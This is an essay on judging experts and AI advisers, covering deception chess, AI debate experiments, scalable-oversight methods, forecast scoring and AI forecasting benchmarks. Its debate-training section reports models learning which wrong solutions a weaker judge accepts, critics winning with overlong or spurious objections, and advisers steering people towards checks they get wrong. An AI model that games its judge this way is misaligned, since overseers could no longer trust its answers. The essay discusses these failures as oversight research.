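Unlike a wine in a competition, a surgeon can explain why a patient needs an operation, and an AI system can defend its answer at any length. Training an AI system on people's approval also rewards it for convincing its judges, whether or not it is right. In 2023 a few chess players tested how a weak player fares when some of his expert advisers want him to lose.

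### Deception chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, suggested the experiment to test whether people could get useful help with AI safety from AI systems they didn't trust. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally beat him. Three stronger players advise him, but two of them are secretly trying to make him lose.

*Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which the organiser, Zane, was the honest adviser. The weak player, Alex, faced Komodo 12, a computer opponent whose rating Zane put at 1200 to 1300. The advisers were not much stronger than Alex, since the four people's ratings ranged very roughly from 800 to 1600. They discussed the moves online for about two and a half hours.

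Alex judged individual moves well enough to win, but he misjudged his advisers, putting a 70% chance on Aphyer, one of the two liars, being the honest one. He said he had concentrated on judging moves rather than people. He took it as a good sign when all three advisers recommended the same move, and he avoided positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to think of one.

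Aphyer had planned to give honest advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. At move 21 he made up a threat to Alex's queen to steer him away from what looked like the best move. A chess engine later showed that the threat was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Late in the game, Zane proposed a sacrifice that would have led to a simple winning endgame, but Alex suspected a trick and turned it down.

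In the second game, Max, who was new to chess, had much stronger advisers, rated about 1900 on Chess.com. His opponent was Komodo 10, officially rated 1400 but probably weaker. Max lost. His decisive mistake was to take a rook on the advice of Blake, a liar, which left his queen open to capture. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook at once. Afterwards he was sure that Blake had lied. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but when told, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

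Max had also misread chess notation, and at least once he played a different move from the one his advisers had suggested. Some commenters argued that a beginner who mixes up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, so the game was weak evidence about deception. Others replied that people who rely on AI will also make basic mistakes in code and algebra, and that a good adviser should prevent them. An honest adviser may even hesitate to pause the game to explain the notation, in case it looks like a trick.

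Zane never organised a third game, though one with three honest advisers would have helped to settle this. One win and one loss would be consistent with any true chance of winning from about 1% to 99%, even if both games had been played under the same conditions. These two also differed in the players, the opponents and the gap in skill. In a follow-up, *AI debate*, readers see a written argument about one position and judge which adviser is truthful. This could produce many more verdicts in the time a single game takes.

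### Setting two experts against each other

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed making use of experts' wish to win.

1. Two copies of an AI system see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which they can attack each other's claims.
3. A human judge decides which of them said the most that was true and useful.
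4. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each copy learns to expose the other's errors.

The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting. They compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go and only has to count the score at the end.

A mathematical example shows how a debate can lead to something the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, when there are actually 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so he asks her how many there are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether one number is prime, and the judge can check that himself.

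Irving and colleagues show that a judge limited to quick checks could in theory settle any question in a class called PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. PSPACE contains all of NP, the class of questions whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists believe it is much larger.

The method fails if Bob knows that Alice's total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a similar problem in 2020, in debates between people about physics puzzles. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains that a debater with the wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument that the honest debater had no short way to answer.

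In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues point out that some experts recognise patterns they can't put into words. In a debate, the answer that is easier to defend may then beat the one that is more likely to be right. A connoisseur who recognises a Rembrandt at a glance might lose to someone with a tidy list of reasons to think it is a copy.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Most early experiments used questions about short stories. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, while the judge had seen little or none of it. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges. The debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) were longer, and judges could question the human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser who had to defend the wrong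 answer half the time.

When Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who answered without help. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more capable, but less accurate when the consultants were, because they believed more capable consultants more often whether or not the consultants were right.

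The debaters in these experiments had information that the judge did not, and could prove part of it with quotations. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges that had the same information as the debaters, and found that debate did not consistently produce better answers than asking the judge directly.

### Newer tests with human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology instead of using a hidden story. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human participants, spread over five versions of the experiment, were not experts, and about half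 started with a false belief about the topic.

The table gives the share of correct choices between two answers. The AI judges in it had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

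Chance could easily explain the changes for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, and might explain the fall for Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement among people who heard a debate was statistically significant. People who heard from a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so debate seems better than consultancy. But judging by the percentages, the two groups had only about 90 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between their final scores. The debate group's final score of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

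People did better when the researchers combined their votes and gave more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confident people were generally more accurate. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

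AI judges who discussed a question tended to follow the majority. Carro and colleagues told each judge to start with a true or a false belief. On a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion favored the correct answer. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the larger mixed panels by six points. This fits the pattern of correlated errors, though judges told to hold a belief may not behave like judges who really hold it.

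### Training a model to convince its judge

A debater that has never trained against a judge may not have learned the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to win a weaker model's approval for its solutions to mathematics problems. The weaker model, acting as judge, could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself. In one version, the judge read only the solution before giving its verdict. In the other, it also read an argument that the solution was wrong, written by a second copy of the solver that gained whatever the solver lost.

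Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the solver was learning which wrong solutions the judge would accept. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. With the critic, accuracy also didn't fall after its peak. This matters more than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

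The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic won with spurious objections, much as models in SepaRank benefited from false commitments.

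Even a well-designed debate may stop working if the gap in ability is too wide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. For a given gap in Elo rating, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the system grew stronger.

### Research that strengthens a mistake

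An honest adviser can still mislead a judge. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could consult a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*. On questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. That may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in the original study came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

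Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right, and a person knows the answers to 40%, regardless of which ones the model gets right. If the person used their own answers when they knew them and the model's otherwise, they would get 40% + 60% × 0.75, or 85%, even if they couldn't judge any of the model's arguments. If the model already knew everything the person knew, they would get only 75%, so the advantage shrinks as models learn more.

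Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and its initial answers were right 75% of the time. In the first experiment, 192 people talked to the AI and were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its initial answers. Half of them had first read arguments for both possible answers. The arguments made no clear difference overall, but they helped when the AI was wrong.

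In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read the AI's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received the AI's list of things to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Bonuses of $15 for each correct answer in the second part of the study did not prevent this.

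Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with many true statements, and participants may have gained confidence each time they confirmed one. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, because it had no randomly chosen group that did the research without seeing the AI's answer. Ten other people worked without the AI and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. The two highest, 90% and 88%, were above the scores of all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

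### Specialists who can only rule things out

One way to protect judges from an adviser's influence is to ask them only about what they know. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness a patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such partial answers to measure an AI system's accuracy on problems that no single specialist can solve.

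1. Each case has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field.
2. The evaluators choose a specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is the one in her field.
3. If she says yes, they have the full answer. If she says no, they have ruled out one option.
4. Among the cases with an option ruled out, they count how often the AI chose that option. Call this share r.

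An AI that is right never chooses an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out. When it is wrong, it chooses the one that she happened to rule out 1 time in K − 1 on average, because the evaluators picked the specialist at random. So r is the AI's error rate divided by K − 1, and

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × r.

For example, if there are four options and the AI chooses the excluded one in 20 of 300 cases, r is 1/15 and the AI's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3/15, or 80%.

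Partial answers carry less information than full ones. To match the precision of n full answers, evaluators need

n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

partial ones. With four options and 80% accuracy, 350 partial answers are as good as 100 full ones. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 7,100.

On multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, 300 partial answers per run gave an average estimate of 92.7%, which matched the figure from the full answer key. The method did badly on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The small original dataset for that task gave an estimate of 11%, with a standard error of about 16 points. Yin and colleagues recommend combining partial answers with whatever full ones are available.

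No specialists took part in these tests, because the researchers generated the partial answers from existing answer keys. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them more when there are more options. If 5% of the exclusions wrongly rule out the right answer, a perfect AI will appear 85% accurate with four options and only 25% accurate with 16. Cardiologists could easily underrate an AI in this way if it recognises unusual forms of heart disease better than they do.

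The method can rank AI systems and measure their accuracy, but for a single case it can only reject an answer. If the cardiologist rules out heart disease and the AI has diagnosed a lung infection, nobody has checked for the infection. The method's advantage is that the AI can't persuade the specialist, because she doesn't need to see its answer or hear its arguments.

### When the judge can check the disputed step

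Arguments help most when they direct the judge to something he can verify. In a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues, people who evaluated summaries with the help of AI-written criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working without help. Someone who reads that a summary leaves out an important event can look for the event in the summary and the original. The judges of Khan's debates could rely on quotations from the story, while Carro's participants mostly had to decide which debater sounded more plausible. This may be why Carro's participants did so much worse, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

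People can also get a check wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore treats the reliability of human oversight as depending on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the first happens at most 20% of the time and the second at most 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time and three independent rounds at most 2.7%. But the rounds are no longer independent if an adviser has learned which checks a person gets wrong and steers every round towards them.

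Alex couldn't check Zane's sacrifice, because its benefit lay in an endgame he didn't know how to assess. Max could have checked Conor's warning about the rook by looking one move ahead and seeing that White would capture his queen.

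## How far can later outcomes settle who was right?

Max learned that Conor had been right about the rook when White took his queen. Later events also settle many disputes between experts, though this can take years. Goldman thought track records, which require neither a contest nor a proof, might be a novice's best evidence. But someone has to turn a list of predictions and outcomes into a score, which is harder when the predictions are probabilities.

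### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. You need many of her forecasts to judge her, and the usual way to combine them is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the mean of

(o − p)²,

where p is the probability she gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose she gives rain a 90% chance on Monday, 60% on Tuesday and 20% on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday. Her score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.14. Someone who says 50% every day always scores 0.25.

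The square gives her a reason to be honest. If she believes the chance of rain is q and announces p, she should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on what she announces, and it is zero when p equals q. If she believes 70%, she expects to score 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Scoring her by the plain distance between o and p would reward exaggeration, because she would expect 0.42 for announcing 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

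Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster says they will, but calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, a clerk who knows only that average can say 30% every day and be calibrated. A meteorologist who says 60% on 40 of the days, when it rains on 24, and 10% on the other 60, when it rains on six, is also calibrated. But her Brier score is 0.15 and the clerk's is 0.21, where lower is better. Murphy showed in 1973 how to split this score into parts, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts. Both forecasters start from 0.21 because they face the same weather, and neither is penalized for poor calibration. The meteorologist's score is then reduced by 0.06 because her forecasts distinguish wetter days from drier ones.

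Small differences in skill take a long time to show. If the true chance of rain is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score 0.01 better than one who says 60%. The second forecaster does better on every dry day, and the expected gap takes about 340 days to reach twice its standard error.

A single outcome may show little except who was cautious. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) scores forecasts by eight AI systems and a prediction market for the 2026 Nobel prize in physics, which went to Francis Halzen. Only one system had listed him, with a chance of about 1%. The score is the sum of the squared errors for every candidate, so lower is better and a score can exceed 1. Fable 5.1 did best with 1.064, although it had not listed Halzen, because it gave its favourite only 10%. GPT-6 Pro gave its favourite 28% and came last. A forecaster who named nobody would have scored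 1, which is better than any of them.

### The Bordeaux equation

Critics taste red Bordeaux while it is young and harsh, and predict how good it will be when it matures. The economist Orley Ashenfelter made the same kind of prediction without tasting the wine. Ashenfelter (2007), in *Predicting the Quality and Prices of Bordeaux Wines*, used 27 vintages from 1952 to 1980 to fit the equation

log(price) = constant + 0.0238 × age + 0.616 × summer temperature − 0.00386 × harvest rain + 0.00117 × winter rain.

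A growing season 1°C warmer raises the price of the mature wine by about 85%. An extra 100 mm of rain in August and September lowers it by about 32%, and an extra 100 mm the previous winter raises it by 12%. The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in log price between vintages, while the wine's age alone accounts for 21%.

Early buyers seem to have ignored the weather. The table gives auction prices as a multiple of the average for the best vintages of the 1960s.

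| Vintage | Price in 1972 | Price from the equation | Price in 1979 | Price in 1989 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1964 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 1967 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 1969 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

In 1972 the four vintages cost nearly the same. By 1979 the two with poor weather had fallen to the level the equation gives. But the equation came later, and Ashenfelter fitted it partly to these vintages, though with a different set of prices, so this is not a record of forecasts.

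Ashenfelter made a real forecast in 1991, predicting that the 1989 and 1990 vintages would be outstanding. Both summers had been far warmer than almost any in his data, so he first asked the statistician Lincoln Moses whether he could trust the equation. Moses suggested looking at the last extreme case, 1961, which had the driest harvest on record and produced a famous wine. He also suggested checking whether good wine came from places that were always that warm, and the Napa Valley in California was one. Many wine writers disagreed with the forecast. Ashenfelter says that they later changed their minds and that almost everyone now ranks both vintages among the best of the previous 50 years.

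That is a small success for an outsider, and the appraisal is Ashenfelter's own. All but one of the growing seasons from 1981 to 2003 were warmer than the historical norm, so the equation tended to predict good vintages. Château owners commonly call every vintage good, so they would also have been right about 1989 and 1990.

The 1982 vintage fits the equation poorly. The weather that year was favorable for good wine, but by 2007 the 1982s cost two or three times as much as the 1989s and 1990s, which Ashenfelter considers better. The critic Robert Parker, who had made his name by praising the 1982s early, could fairly claim that the market had proved him right. Ashenfelter thinks the buyers wanted a status symbol. He may be right, but he had used prices to measure quality everywhere else. A price also reflects what people believe about a wine, so a critic with enough readers can help bring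 about the price he predicts.

### How to pass a test without knowing anything

Anyone can look up the weather and check Ashenfelter's sums. Suppose instead that a forecaster keeps her method secret, and a farmer checks her daily forecasts against the weather for calibration, meaning that it should rain on about 40% of the days when she gives a 40% chance of rain. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that she can pass this test without knowing anything about the weather.

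A weather forecaster can make her stated probabilities match how often it rains using only her past record and a way to choose at random. Suppose it has rained too often after her forecasts of 40% and too rarely after her forecasts of 50%. If she says 40% today, rain will make that record worse and a dry day will improve it. If she says 50%, the reverse is true. She picks one of the two at random, with odds chosen so that the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains. Over many days, it will rain on about 40% of the days she says 40%, and the same holds for every other forecast she uses often. Her forecasts may still not help a farmer decide when to cut his hay.

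Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that tests other than calibration have the same problem. His proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature moved first and the forecaster saw the true chances of rain, the forecaster could pass by repeating them. Under a standard theorem about such games, the order of moves makes no difference when the players can randomise. So some randomised method of forecasting must be very likely to pass whatever the weather. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* lists nine papers with results of this kind.

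These results assume that the farmer announces his test in advance, sees only forecasts and weather, and wants a true expert to pass however the weather really works. The economist Colin Stewart shows that testing generally becomes possible if the farmer relaxes the last demand. The farmer needs prior beliefs about how the weather works, and he must accept a small chance, judged by those beliefs, of failing a true expert. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) restricts the expert to theories that someone could learn from data. The expert must name a date by which she will know enough to make a sharp prediction, and an ignorant forecaster cannot pass this test by faking expertise.

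A second forecaster makes the farmer's job much easier. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, even if the farmer knows nothing about the weather.

In a basic version of the comparison, the farmer divides the probability that forecaster A gave to each day's outcome by the probability that forecaster B gave it, then multiplies the daily results together. If A says there is an 80% chance of rain and B says 50%, a rainy day multiplies A's lead by 1.6 and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4. If the true chance is 80%, ten typical days include eight rainy ones and put A ahead by about 7 to 1. Thirty days with the same share of rain put A ahead by about 320 to 1.

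Drawing lots doesn't help B here. If A's probabilities are the true ones, B cannot expect to gain on A whatever she says, and her chance of ever getting 20 to 1 ahead is at most 5%. Her trick worked against a fixed standard, but a rival who knows the true chances changes forecasts with the weather. If B's forecasts are almost the same as A's, the farmer can't tell who is better, but he loses little by listening to B.

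Stewart and Yossi Feinberg, in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking each forecaster's calibration separately within each group of days on which the other gave the same forecast. The clerk who always says 30% would fail this test, because it rains on 60% of the days when the meteorologist says 60% and on 10% of the days when she says 10%.

People also compare forecasters in practice. *On comparison of expert* (2017) points out that someone who rejects a forecaster must turn to another or to her own intuition, which is probably an untested forecaster too. But the guarantee in Al-Najjar and Weinstein holds only if one of the two forecasters is informed. If neither is, the farmer will still find one ahead of the other. The theorems also concern long series of forecasts, so they cannot help a patient whose two surgeons disagree about one operation.

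### Cancers that appear after a clear scan

Manheim doubted that anyone would follow up patients to see whether an AI system had found cancers that radiologists could not see. A Swedish trial came close to doing this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to two groups for breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and estimated each woman's risk, which determined whether one or two of them read her X-rays.

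Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result, so false alarms were no more common in the AI group.

To calculate those detection rates, the researchers had to know how many cancers the screening had missed. Radiologists could not tell them by looking at the same images again, so the researchers waited for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due. Some are tumours that the radiologists overlooked, and others grew quickly after the scan. The interval cancer rate measures how well a screening method protects women, and it does not depend on the people who read the images assessing their own work.

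There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper limit of 18% narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

Based on the detection rates and interval cancers, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, which matches the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never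 have caused harm. All of them count as successes in the detection rate. Finding out how many of these women benefited would take further screening rounds and, eventually, figures on deaths.

A larger trial could settle whether the 12% reduction is real, but it would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size by the usual standard. The Swedish trial tested radiologists using this AI system, so it can't show how well the system would do alone.

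### AI forecasters and the people they copy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political and economic predictions and found that they were barely better than guesses. He later identified a small group of people, whom he called superforecasters, with much better records. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a comparison of superforecasters with AI systems. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The index rises as the Brier score falls, so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. The superforecasters' 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

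In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41. The institute warned that the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, and that its adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time.

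*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone, though they do best in teams, and could hardly update their forecasts. Its more general objection is that half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the forecasters see the current price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

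In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. It was 70.93 on the market questions, and three quarters of leaderboard entries scored no higher. Of 527 forecasters with enough results, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each looks better than the price if tested alone. So most of these systems, like the guru's followers, added nothing to what they had been told. A high score did not reveal this, but comparing them with the price did.

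The same analysis found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions had fallen by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts. The pool of questions had become harder, which shifted the scale.

A contest with fresh questions for both sides avoids some of these problems. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points per question, meaning they gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability that the bots did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts their latest lead at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first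 place in another Metaculus tournament in August. He had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people, and he now works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. These records can separate both groups from ordinary forecasters, but they can't yet show which of the two is better.

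A good record on such questions may not carry over to other subjects. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Anyone who said 5% gets a Brier score of 0.90 on that question. This miss proves little by itself, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, but Alexander says the same forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

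### Outcomes that come late or never

The Swedish researchers published their figures on interval cancers nearly five years after the first woman joined the trial. By then, a company may have replaced its AI system several times. Answers to questions about the next few decades will come too late to help anyone choose a forecaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests holding tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to the people who do well. This assumes that skill at short-range forecasts carries over to long-range ones.

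Rare harms also take very large samples to detect. Suppose a treatment seriously harms one patient in 10,000, and an AI system halves that rate. A trial would need about 940,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

A record may also stop being relevant when the world changes. The Bordeaux equation adds 85% to the price for every extra degree, however hot the summer already is. This worked in the warm years around 1990, but vines can't survive unlimited heat, so the equation must fail above some temperature that can't be determined from the old vintages.

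Forecasts can also change what happens. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. If a bank predicts that a company will fail and cuts off its credit, the prediction may come true only because the company lost that credit.

Advice is hardest to check when the judge rejects it. Suppose an AI system recommends treatments for 100 patients, and the doctor follows the 80 recommendations that match her own choice and overrules the other 20. The results for the 80 patients can't show whether the doctor or the AI is better, because both chose the same treatment. If the AI was right about all 20 others, the record will show only that some of the doctor's patients did badly, and she may attribute that to their illness. When both treatments seem acceptable, a hospital can assign them at random,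 as the Swedish trial did with its two kinds of screening. But it can't randomly assign a treatment that every doctor considers dangerous, even if the AI is right to recommend it.

The same gap affects advice about policy, because a government that raises a tax never sees what would have happened otherwise. About a year ago, according to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions like "if this happens, what follows?" than on ordinary ones. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations, to test whether AI systems can forecast the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what difference it makes.
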